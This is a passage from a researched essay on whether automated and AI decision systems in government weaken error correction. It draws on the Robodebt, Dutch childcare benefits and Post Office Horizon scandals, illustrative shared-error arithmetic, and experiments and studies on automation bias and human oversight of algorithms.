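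Kulveit and colleagues mention that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review, and that any review may depend on more AI. Joan's two caseworkers already had a simple version of this problem. Shared errors do a lot of damage even when they are a small fraction of all errors.

Take three checks that each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the errors survive, or 0.8 per cent. Now let c be the share of errors that fool all three because they read the same output. The checks treat the remaining errors independently, as before, so

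surviving share = c + (1 − c) × 0.008

If c is 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, so about 107 in every 1,000 errors survive, up from 8. These numbers are illustrative, and c would differ between agencies and between tools. But even if c were 0.008, or fewer than one error in a hundred, the number that survive would nearly double.

Adding more reviewers who read the same output hardly helps. A fourth lowers the share of errors that survive from 10.7 to 10.1 per cent, and no number of them can lower it below c. Changing what one reviewer reads works much better. Suppose the third opens the original documents and still misses 20 per cent of errors, including 20 per cent of those that the other two both miss. Then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0272 of the errors survive, or 2.7 per cent. The tribunal did this for Joan when it looked at her bank statement.

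Shared error existed before AI. Two clerks who learned the rules from the same faulty manual make the same mistakes, and a second reviewer often defers to the first. The erosion argument therefore holds only if model outputs raise c above its level among people. That is likely where everybody reads the same summary, but it isn't true by definition.

### AI as a way to scrutinise agencies

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could make government easier to check. He says governments have long needed experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts are doing. He traces this problem in American law to 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. Judges could not tell whether a freight rate was right. Over the following decades they came to ask whether the commission had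 kept a record, held a hearing and relied on enough evidence.

By his account, courts still mostly check procedure, and agencies respond by producing paperwork that will survive a lawsuit. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations on an environmental case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The procedures have also made understanding harder. A recent revision of the American standard for fine-particle air pollution changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

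A model could help a judge, a legislator or a campaign group find the few assumptions in such a record on which the conclusion depends. It could do this cheaply, and these users have every reason to look for mistakes. Caputo is particularly hopeful about decisions like Joan's, which agencies make in huge numbers under fairly definite rules. Appeals reach only a few of them, but auditors can sample the rest and estimate rates of error and bias.

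He proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An important enough update to a model would count as a change to the rule the model applies, so the agency would have to go through a formal process before making the update. Courts would base their deference to an agency on whether it had audited its systems to a set standard, rather than on its claim to expertise.

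This reply could succeed even if the first four links of the chain hold. Even if every caseworker were rushed and badly trained, the agency might still correct its mistakes faster because somebody outside it had the data and tools to find them. But the outsiders would have to work from the original records. If they read the agency's summaries, or used a similar model that makes similar mistakes, they would add to c.

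Hartzog and Silbey's objection to proposals like Caputo's is that organisations water down even well-meant safeguards when people have strong incentives to save money or finish the job quickly. Caputo doesn't predict that agencies will adopt his scheme, and he says it is uncertain how the politics would go and whether agencies and courts could carry it out well. So the three disagree less about what good safeguards could do than about whether anyone will maintain them.

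### Weak review before AI, and the limits of the critique

In a 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz describes Andrew Perlman's exchange with Hartzog and Silbey. Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, thinks they compare AI's faults with an ideal of how institutions ought to work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Joan is in that position when she opens her refusal letter, and she would be better off with a chatbot's advice to ask for the payroll entries.

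The shared-error formula can support this reply too. Suppose that three overworked human reviewers each miss 60 per cent of errors, independently. Then 21.6 per cent of errors (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) get past all three. Now suppose that a tool caused all three to miss the same tenth of errors, but cut each reviewer's miss rate on the rest to 20 per cent, still independently. Only 10.7 per cent would get through. The agency would have a new kind of failure but half as many missed errors. Showing that AI has eroded review therefore requires measuring how good the review was before.

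If officials already miss most errors, that is also a reason for caution, because claimants then depend heavily on tribunals and newspapers to catch them, and any damage to those institutions would do more harm. Horwitz says the disagreement is between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and a precautionary approach to a harm that might be irreversible. Horwitz suspects that institutions were declining before AI arrived and that AI is speeding up the decline.

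The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who admires Hartzog and Silbey's work, raises a friendlier objection. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he wants them to add the word "Generative" to their title, because he thinks their critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI. This would limit the argument to systems such as language models. Hartzog and Silbey define their subject more broadly and include facial recognition and automated decision systems. Robodebt and Horizon give their broader definition some support, since neither used a language model and both errors lasted for years. But if Marcus is right about the cause, governments could avoid much of the damage by choosing different software.

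### What each side should expect to see

Both sides could accept that officials will do less checking by hand, and both would expect faster decisions and fewer appeals, so none of these changes can settle the dispute.

Agencies that use AI well are the best place to look for evidence. Hartzog and Silbey claim that AI harms institutions even in its best deployments, so they should expect correction to get worse in an agency that keeps a full dossier, publishes its audits and lets outsiders examine its records. Caputo should expect correction to improve there. To test these predictions, researchers could measure the share of wrong decisions that claimants manage to challenge and the number of months between an error's first appearance and its repair for everyone affected. If correction got worse only in agencies with poor records, Caputo would be right that documentation matters, and Hartzog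 and Silbey's claim about design would be too strong.

The comparison would have to continue until after most of the staff who learned the work before the software arrived have left. They can go on catching the software's mistakes for years, so a good result in the third year wouldn't refute a prediction about lost skill. Once most of them have left, Caputo would expect overseers to need fewer hours to examine a decision of a given complexity, while Hartzog and Silbey would expect the agency to have few people left who could answer the overseers' questions.

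Testing Marcus's objection requires comparing offices that use fixed-rule programs with offices that use language models. If the ability to correct errors declines as quickly in the first group as in the second, generative AI is not the main cause of the decline.

The prediction by Kulveit and colleagues will take the longest to test. If they are right, governments that come to rely on revenue from AI will be slower to correct errors, even errors they know about, and the delay will grow most for people whose work and taxes the state no longer needs.

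All of these comparisons except the one between kinds of software need figures from before the change. An agency that replaces its clerks with software cannot show whether the software's mistakes last longer unless it recorded how long the clerks' mistakes lasted.

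## Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Horizon: how long correction took

Official inquiries and court judgments have reconstructed how three governments handled large errors they made using software. Under a welfare scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from people who didn't owe it. The Dutch tax authority took back whole years of childcare benefit because of small gaps in parents' paperwork. In Britain, the state-owned Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because Horizon, its accounting system, showed losses that never happened.

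All three countries had independent courts, a free press and regular elections throughout. The inquiries show where correction stalled, but they contain no comparable figures for clerks' mistakes.

### Robodebt

Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, said the government wanted the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

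Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight, which she reports herself. Robodebt divided the tax office's figure for her annual income by 26 and compared the result with her reports. If the two differed, the government asked her to explain. If she didn't answer or no longer had her payslips, it treated the average as her real earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that the debt then came from the gap between averaged and reported income.

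Mia is an invented student who gets a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 in that fortnight. (The real rates were more complicated.) From July to December she studies, earns nothing and reports this correctly. In January she leaves the benefit for a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, which she keeps until the tax year ends in June.

- Benefit she received, correctly: 13 × 500 = A$6,500
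- Earnings on record at the tax office: 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000
- Average per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- Benefit due on that average: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$200 a fortnight
- Debt: 13 × (500 − 200) = A$3,900

Mia owes nothing but receives a demand for A$3,900. The arithmetic is correct, but averaging assigns half of her wages to months when she had no job.

Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. Suppose another claimant earned A$2,000 in each of two fortnights and nothing in the rest of the year, and reported none of it. She was not entitled to benefits in those two fortnights, so she owes A$1,000. But her average fortnightly income is A$4,000 ÷ 26, or about A$154, which is below the A$400 threshold, so the program would calculate no debt.

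The method works only for people who earn about the same all year. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

In December 2014, before the program had produced any debts, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging probably did not comply with social security law. The commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left this out and claimed that no change in the law was necessary. The ministers who had to decide never saw the lawyers' advice.

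Claimants, journalists and academics then rediscovered the error from outside. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the commission's report by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2017 Whiteford warned about averaging, although he could hardly believe the department was doing it.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. He made several such rulings that year, and other members agreed with him. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's upper tier, which publishes its decisions. Instead it accepted each ruling, dropped or recalculated that one debt, and kept using averages for everyone else. First-tier rulings were not public, so the next claimant usually didn't know that someone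 had already won with the same argument. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived numerous rulings of this kind and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The commission found that the departments had misled one of those agencies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

The department tried the same tactic in court. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the department recalculated her debt to zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay off an alleged debt of more than A$2,700. The department obtained her actual pay records and found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48. This time the case continued, and in November 2019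 the government conceded. The Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the department had no material before it that could support the debt.

Eight days before the court's order, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Its Solicitor-General had told it in September that it would lose. The government would probably not have asked for that advice without the lawsuits.

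Robodebt claimants brought a class action in 2019, and the government settled it a year later, agreeing to refund what it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Some of that evidence was new to the claimants, who reopened the settlement, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The scheme was expected to bring in A$1.7 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, of which A$1.76 billion is cancelled and refunded debts.

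Holding people responsible has been the least successful stage of correction. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct over Robodebt. But when the case was settled in 2025, the head of the Australian Council of Social Service said nobody had yet held the scheme's designers to account.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

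Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later prove what they paid. The harm came from both a risk score, which helped the tax authority decide whom to check, and a separate repayment rule, which determined what happened to anyone who failed the check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model, which the Dutch tax authority used from 2013. The model was trained on past cases and scored applications for the likelihood of error or fraud. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores, but could not see why they had scored high. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

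The repayment rule needed no software. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and she has to pay the other €2,000 herself, but she can prove only €1,800 of that. Under a proportional rule, she would keep the benefit on the €11,800 of costs that she can document:

11,800 × (10,000 ÷ 12,000) = €9,833

She would have owed €167, but the tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so she had to repay the full €10,000. Parents who had claimed for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros. If officials also judged the mistake deliberate or grossly negligent, they refused to let her repay in instalments she could afford.

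Parliament had passed the law that allowed this reading, and in 2013 it demanded a tougher line after reporters revealed that Bulgarian gangs had been defrauding the benefits system. The most surprising failure was in the courts. Parents appealed, but for years the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed with the tax authority that the law left no room for proportionality. Uneasy district judges mostly followed its rulings. In October 2019 the Division decided that the authority could weigh a family's circumstances after all. Parliament had not changed the relevant text, so the judges could have read it this way earlier. In a 2021 review of its own case law, the Division admitted that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

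In the Dutch case, appeals, which normally provide a fresh review of a decision, made things worse because whenever a parent lost, the authority could cite that judgment against the next parent.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents who used the same childminding agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. That August the National Ombudsman published a report on the same group and also recommended compensation. The government finally moved under pressure from several people who shared what they knew: Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents; the reporters Jan Kleinnijenhuis of Trouw and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws; and two members of parliament from different parties, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, who kept asking questions when they got incomplete answers. A parliamentary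 committee concluded in December 2020 that parliament, ministers, officials and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

Compensating the parents has taken much longer than stopping the practice did. About 69,000 people registered, and the authorities recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement from February, says that every recognised parent has now had a full assessment and receives at least €30,000. About 7,400 parents were contesting the result. Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim additional damages. By March, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), about 19,000 had done so and 3,300 had received compensation. A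 commission that assesses actual losses had 9,000 parents in its queue and would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked those parents to choose a quicker route.

Judges have struggled to speed this up. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual losses had completely stalled, that the benefits office was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale, and that fining it for lateness had become counterproductive. The district court of Midden-Nederland disagreed and continued to impose fines of €50 a day, up to €15,000 per case, because parents otherwise have no way to enforce a ruling. As Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports, the court justified this unusual disagreement by noting that the Council of State had itself stressed the value of dissent after the scandal. This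 is an improvement on the years when lower courts followed case law they doubted, but neither court has found an order that the office will obey.

In September the redress operation was completing about 300 additional claims a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). If 675 a month would meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, the operation would finish around the middle of 2029 at a steady 300. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of redress, told parliament in October that a year's delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

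Some records are also still missing. The National Ombudsman upheld a complaint from a father who requested his personal file in 2021 and never received it, despite repeated promises. The redress office had stopped providing these files in December 2024, three months before the government announced that it would, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden*. Money can't repair all the harm either. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter of 25 September, concerns help for the young people whom the authorities removed from affected families. The debts did not necessarily cause each removal, but the letter treats the wrongful claims and what followed as accumulated harm by the state.

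### Horizon

The Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999 and 2000. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Their staff entered each sale, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference appeared as a shortfall, and her contract made her liable for losses, as Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu’s role in the Post Office scandal* explains.

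Some shortfalls came from faults in the software. The High Court later examined one at Dalmellington in Scotland, where the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, as £32,000 in total, and showed £24,000 as missing. Joan Pike's payroll file contained a similar duplication, which she could prove with a bank statement. A subpostmaster had only Horizon's own records and could not see most of them.

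Many subpostmasters paid the shortfalls out of their savings. Others could not open the branch the next morning unless the accounts balanced, so they signed accounts showing that the cash was there, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. The Post Office could prosecute cases in which it was also the alleged victim and the investigator, and it brought over 600 of the prosecutions that ended in conviction, according to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*. The courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody showed otherwise. In all, they convicted about 1,000 people, and 236 went to prison.

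An early chance to correct the error came in a civil case against Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Lancashire. Jason Coyne, a court-appointed expert, examined her records in 2004 and found the system defective. The Post Office paid her to settle and kept the terms confidential, so no other subpostmaster could use the report. Post Office helpline staff also told many callers that nobody else was having such problems, which gave them good reason to think the fault was their own.

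Computer Weekly reduced the subpostmasters' isolation in May 2009 by publishing the stories of seven of them. One of the seven, Alan Bates, brought others together. Members of parliament, led by James Arbuthnot, then pressed the Post Office to hire independent accountants, who reported software faults in July 2013. That month Simon Clarke, a lawyer for the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Prosecutions dwindled and ended in 2015, but the Post Office did not tell the people already convicted about Clarke's warning, and it kept insisting that Horizon was reliable.

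A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which spent £100 million of public money defending itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. The Post Office lost on the contracts in March 2019 and on the software that December, when Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The evidence before him included Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The claimants settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

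The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others still stood in January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about Bates and his fellow claimants. Within five months Parliament had passed an act that quashed convictions as a group. By March 2026 the act had cleared 611 people, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The facts had been public since the 2019 judgment, and a journalist could have told the story ten years earlier. The drama made millions of voters care, which the reporting and the ruling had not done.

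By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87 per cent of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. But claimants waited an average of 143 days for a fixed offer, against a target of 30, and 450 days for a full assessment, according to The Justice Gap's account of a parliamentary committee's report. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that 63 of the 555 people who won the case still had an open claim or had not made one, nearly seven years after the judgment. In June the government told the committee that some claims might not be settled in 2026, LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported.

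Nobody has yet faced a criminal trial over the Horizon prosecutions. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered the suffering and the compensation but left blame for later, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. It said Post Office bosses had "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. By May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest. They hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028 but warned that without more money this could be delayed by up to five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to the costs, but it had paid nothing by May 2026.

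### Comparing the delays

The table counts a court defeat only when a higher court rejected the central rule or claim. Individual claimants had already won smaller victories, such as the Australian tribunal rulings.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2015 | 2005 (benefit law), 2013 (risk model) | 1999–2000 |
| First documented warning | December 2014, department's lawyers | March 2017, tax authority's legal adviser | 2004, expert in the Wolstenholme case |
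| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019 (strict rule), July 2020 (risk model) | 2015 (Post Office prosecutions) |
| First court defeat | November 2019, *Amato* | October 2019, Council of State | March 2019 (contracts), December 2019 (software) |
| Official finding | July 2023, Royal Commission | December 2020, parliamentary committee | July 2025, first volume of the inquiry |
| Compensation | About A$2.4 billion, mostly cancelled and refunded debts | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | £1,731 million by September 2026 |
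| People harmed | Over 440,000 | Over 43,000 parents, and their children | About 1,000 convicted, over 14,000 compensated |
| Years from warning to halt | 4.9 | 2.6 (strict rule) | About 11 |

These delays depend heavily on what we count as a warning. Measured from public criticism, the delay was just under three years for Robodebt, starting at the end of 2016, and six years for Horizon, starting with the 2009 article. The Dutch figure understates the delay, because parents had been losing appeals against the strict rule long before Palmen wrote her memo. For Horizon, "halt" means only that the Post Office stopped prosecuting, since it kept the software and left the convictions in place.

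Even on the most generous count, years passed between the warning and the halt. Compensation has taken even longer in the Netherlands, where the strict rule ended in 2019 but the government expects to still be paying damages after 2027.

### Who failed first and who got the errors corrected

In each case the agency's internal check failed first. Government lawyers in Australia gave the right advice, but the people who wrote the Cabinet proposal left it out. The Dutch tax authority ignored its own adviser. Post Office managers had an expert's report in 2004 and paid to keep it secret. These cases cast doubt on the idea that a human reviewer inside an agency protects the public, because in each agency at least one person reviewed the system and got it right.

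The outside institutions that failed had mostly relied on the agency's own account. The Australian ombudsman worked from what the departments told it, Dutch judges adopted the authority's reading of the law, and British criminal courts convicted people on Horizon's figures. These institutions shared the agency's error, as in Joan's case. All three countries had the institutions Harari lists as able to oppose a mistaken government, but for years those institutions did very little to correct the errors.

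The people who succeeded in challenging these systems had obtained their own evidence. Amato's lawyers had her pay records, which disproved the averaged income. The Dutch reporters and members of parliament got hold of internal documents, and the 555 subpostmasters forced Fujitsu's error log into court. The court cases also took money. Victoria Legal Aid paid for the Australian test cases. It would not have made sense for a claimant with a debt of A$2,700 to pay for a Federal Court case herself. Bates and the other subpostmasters needed a commercial funder, which is why so little of their settlement was left.

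Several institutions contributed to these corrections. In Australia, litigants did the most. In the Netherlands, reporters and two stubborn politicians mattered more than the courts, which were slow to change their position. Correcting Horizon took a trade magazine, then members of parliament, then litigants, and finally a television drama. It is fair to argue that democracy should work this way, with one institution acting when another fails. But each correction also depended on a few persistent people, and such people probably don't exist for every faulty program.

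### How much of it was the software

It helps to ask what would have happened if we had removed one ingredient at a time.

Robodebt would have been a small scandal without the software. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015, but they checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the automated scheme at one point sent that many letters in a week. Automation increased the scale of the error about 50-fold and removed the official who might have telephoned an employer. But the program performed exactly the calculation the department ordered. The fault lay in the policy, which was unlawful and which ministers were keen on because they believed cheating was widespread. A summary released by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, records the commission's evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

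Of the three cases, the Dutch one depended least on software. If the tax authority had picked parents at random, the strict repayment rule would have ruined about as many families, although different ones. The authority also chose many of them without any score, by stopping payments to everyone who used a suspect childminding agency. The model concentrated checks on particular groups, including people without Dutch nationality, and made suspicions look like findings. That was a serious wrong, but under a proportional repayment rule most of the ruined families would have faced only small bills.

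Horizon is the only one of the three cases in which faulty code produced the false figures, but the code alone did not cause the accusations and convictions. Subpostmasters were accused because their contract let the Post Office charge them for losses it had not proved. If the contract had required proof first, the fault at Dalmellington would have led to a phone call and a correction. Subpostmasters were then convicted because the prosecutor hid what it knew.

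The responsible bodies denied the problem in all three cases, and their denial accounts for most of the time between warning and halt. This weakens the more hopeful view that AI tools could help outsiders understand what agencies do. Whiteford already understood averaging in 2017, and a better analysis would not have stopped Robodebt any sooner, because the department already had enough analysis. In the Horizon trials, such tools might have helped the defence search Fujitsu's logs for faults, but only if the Post Office had handed over the logs.

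### What carries over to language models

Robodebt applied a fixed rule, the Dutch model produced a risk score, and Horizon was accounting software with bugs. None of them was a language model, which is partly why correction was possible.

The Australian error was the same for everyone. Mia could redo her sum by hand, and a lawyer who won against income averaging in one case had an argument that applied to hundreds of thousands of others. Language models can go wrong in a different way each time. One summary may leave out a phone call, and another may get a date wrong or attribute a statement to the wrong person. Journalists who compared a hundred refusal letters might find a hundred unrelated mistakes, and a court might see no common question to settle in a class action. But a mistake that affects one person does less damage than a faulty formula applied to 440,000, and a bad instruction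 to a language model could still produce a common error, which outsiders would find in much the same way.

Agencies that use language models will probably respond to detected errors in almost all the same ways. They can still concede single cases to avoid a precedent, keep an expert's report confidential, or demand that claimants prove a negative, and they will still have budgets to protect. One form of denial will probably become harder. The Post Office could insist for years that its computer system was robust because many people assumed that computers were, but most people have now heard that language models make things up. Officials who can't defend the model may instead point out that a person signed the letter.

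### Errors that nobody found

The table contains only failures that somebody detected, and it can't tell us how many others there are.

Most known claimants in the main scheme for Horizon shortfalls came forward well over a year after the High Court judgment, even though the case was already famous. The scheme had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 by July 2026, more than four fifths of the total. Others may never come forward. The parliamentary committee found that 174 people had not answered letters about their convictions, and a lawyer for claimants thought that many were too frightened or distrustful to open them. The National Audit Office's *Government compensation schemes improve claims process but overall costs remain uncertain* concluded in 2026 that all the open compensation schemes it examined, including Horizon's, still had more to do to reach people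 who might be eligible.

Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which also produced false shortfalls. The government opened a compensation scheme for Capture only on 29 October 2025 (*Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026), about a quarter of a century after Horizon replaced it. A 2020 version of this table would have left Capture out. Investigators found it because Horizon had made people suspicious of the Post Office's older software, and the government has now ordered an investigation of any other software the branches used. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, and in July 2026 it had still not finished reviewing those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

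The average delay among known cases is too low because it leaves out faulty programs that nobody has found. Suppose ten faulty programs started 20 years ago, and outsiders found three of them, after 3, 5 and 11 years. The average delay among the known cases is 6.3 years. If the other seven are still running undetected, the average over all ten is already (3 + 5 + 11 + 7 × 20) ÷ 10 = 15.9 years, and it will keep growing until they are found.

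The table is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only cases that became scandals. Public agencies may correct hundreds of errors within days of staff noticing them, and none of these would appear in the table. We don't know which bias is larger. We therefore can't average the three delays to estimate how quickly democracies usually correct errors, or assume that another agency's software works because it has had no scandal.

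## Whether officials catch a model's mistakes

Scandals can't show how often officials catch a mistake before it does harm, because nobody holds an inquiry into mistakes that were caught in time. Experiments are better for this, because researchers can give people advice that is false, or that other evidence contradicts, and count how many follow it.

### The Dutch school board experiments

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments of this kind in the Netherlands. Each participant played a member of a secondary school's board who had to choose which of three teachers, all hired for a trial period, to let go. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so members of the public were realistic participants.

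A table showed a short written assessment of each teacher by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told all participants that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. They told a random half that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. If people defer to machines, more of them should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when they think an algorithm scored her.

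Among 605 members of the public in February 2020, 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 per cent did so when it came from consultants. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. In March the researchers repeated the test with 904 other people and got 10.8 and 9.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. They concluded there was no sign of automation bias.

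The March experiment also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent dismissed her under the Dutch name and 12.3 per cent under the Moroccan one. This is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with existing beliefs, such as a stereotype.

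The finding is fairly weak. If names made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in the predicted direction about 4 per cent of the time, and in either direction, which is the stricter test, 8 per cent of the time. Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group the Moroccan name raised dismissals from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent among people who thought an algorithm had produced them. The experiment was too small to tell whether these two effects differ, so on its own it provides little evidence about selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

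Since 2011, Kentucky judges have had to consider a defendant's risk score before trial. A 2018 study of court records by Megan Stevenson, cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. These were real decisions, but the cases may have differed in ways the records don't show.

The third experiment took place in February 2021 with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, a few weeks after the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. This time 4.8 per cent followed the low score when it came from an algorithm and 8.6 per cent when it came from consultants, so they trusted the algorithm less. They were also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0 per cent) than the one with the Dutch name (8.3 per cent).

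Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results to the scandal. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, there was no significant difference between the algorithm and the consultants. But civil servants answering a survey for a panel linked to the government may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced. If the scandal was the cause, reporters and members of parliament corrected one agency and also made officials elsewhere more careful, at least for a few weeks.

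These experiments are weaker evidence about catching mistakes than they seem, because the task had no right answer. A participant who believed the scores were 95 per cent accurate could reasonably have followed them, and ignoring them may have been the mistake. The contradictory evidence was also in the same table as the score, whereas Joan Pike's caseworker would have had to open a separate note, with forty other files waiting. And each participant made only one decision. Automation bias is well documented among pilots and medical staff, who work every day with equipment that is usually right, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could come to defer more in the same way.

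### What officials report and what Green doubts

Thea Snow asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools and found that deference was rare, according to *From satisficing to artificing*, The Living Library's summary of her paper. Most combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, and the next largest group ignored the tool. Their approach seemed to depend on how well they understood the tool, whether they saw any value in it, whether it matched their expectations, whether they had a chance to modify it and what they thought of human judgement. But interviews measure deference poorly, because officials who accept wrong advice without noticing can't report it.

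Ben Green is much more pessimistic. When governments write rules to get the benefits of an algorithm without its risks, they usually require a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that most research shows people can't do this reliably.

He also thinks the rules can do harm by giving everyone a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have considered too risky. When the system fails, the company that sold it and the officials who chose it can blame the person who was supposed to check it. So a human-oversight rule can weaken two stages of correction, by failing to detect errors and by assigning responsibility to someone who had little chance of preventing them.

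The Dutch results don't refute Green, even though most participants overrode the score. Oversight works only if people reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. An official who rejects half of all outputs at random will catch half the errors but also reject half the correct outputs.

Some of the pessimistic research may understate how well officials catch a model's mistakes, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These workers had no stake in the result and a reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks in some other studies, but the evidence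 for it was much weaker.

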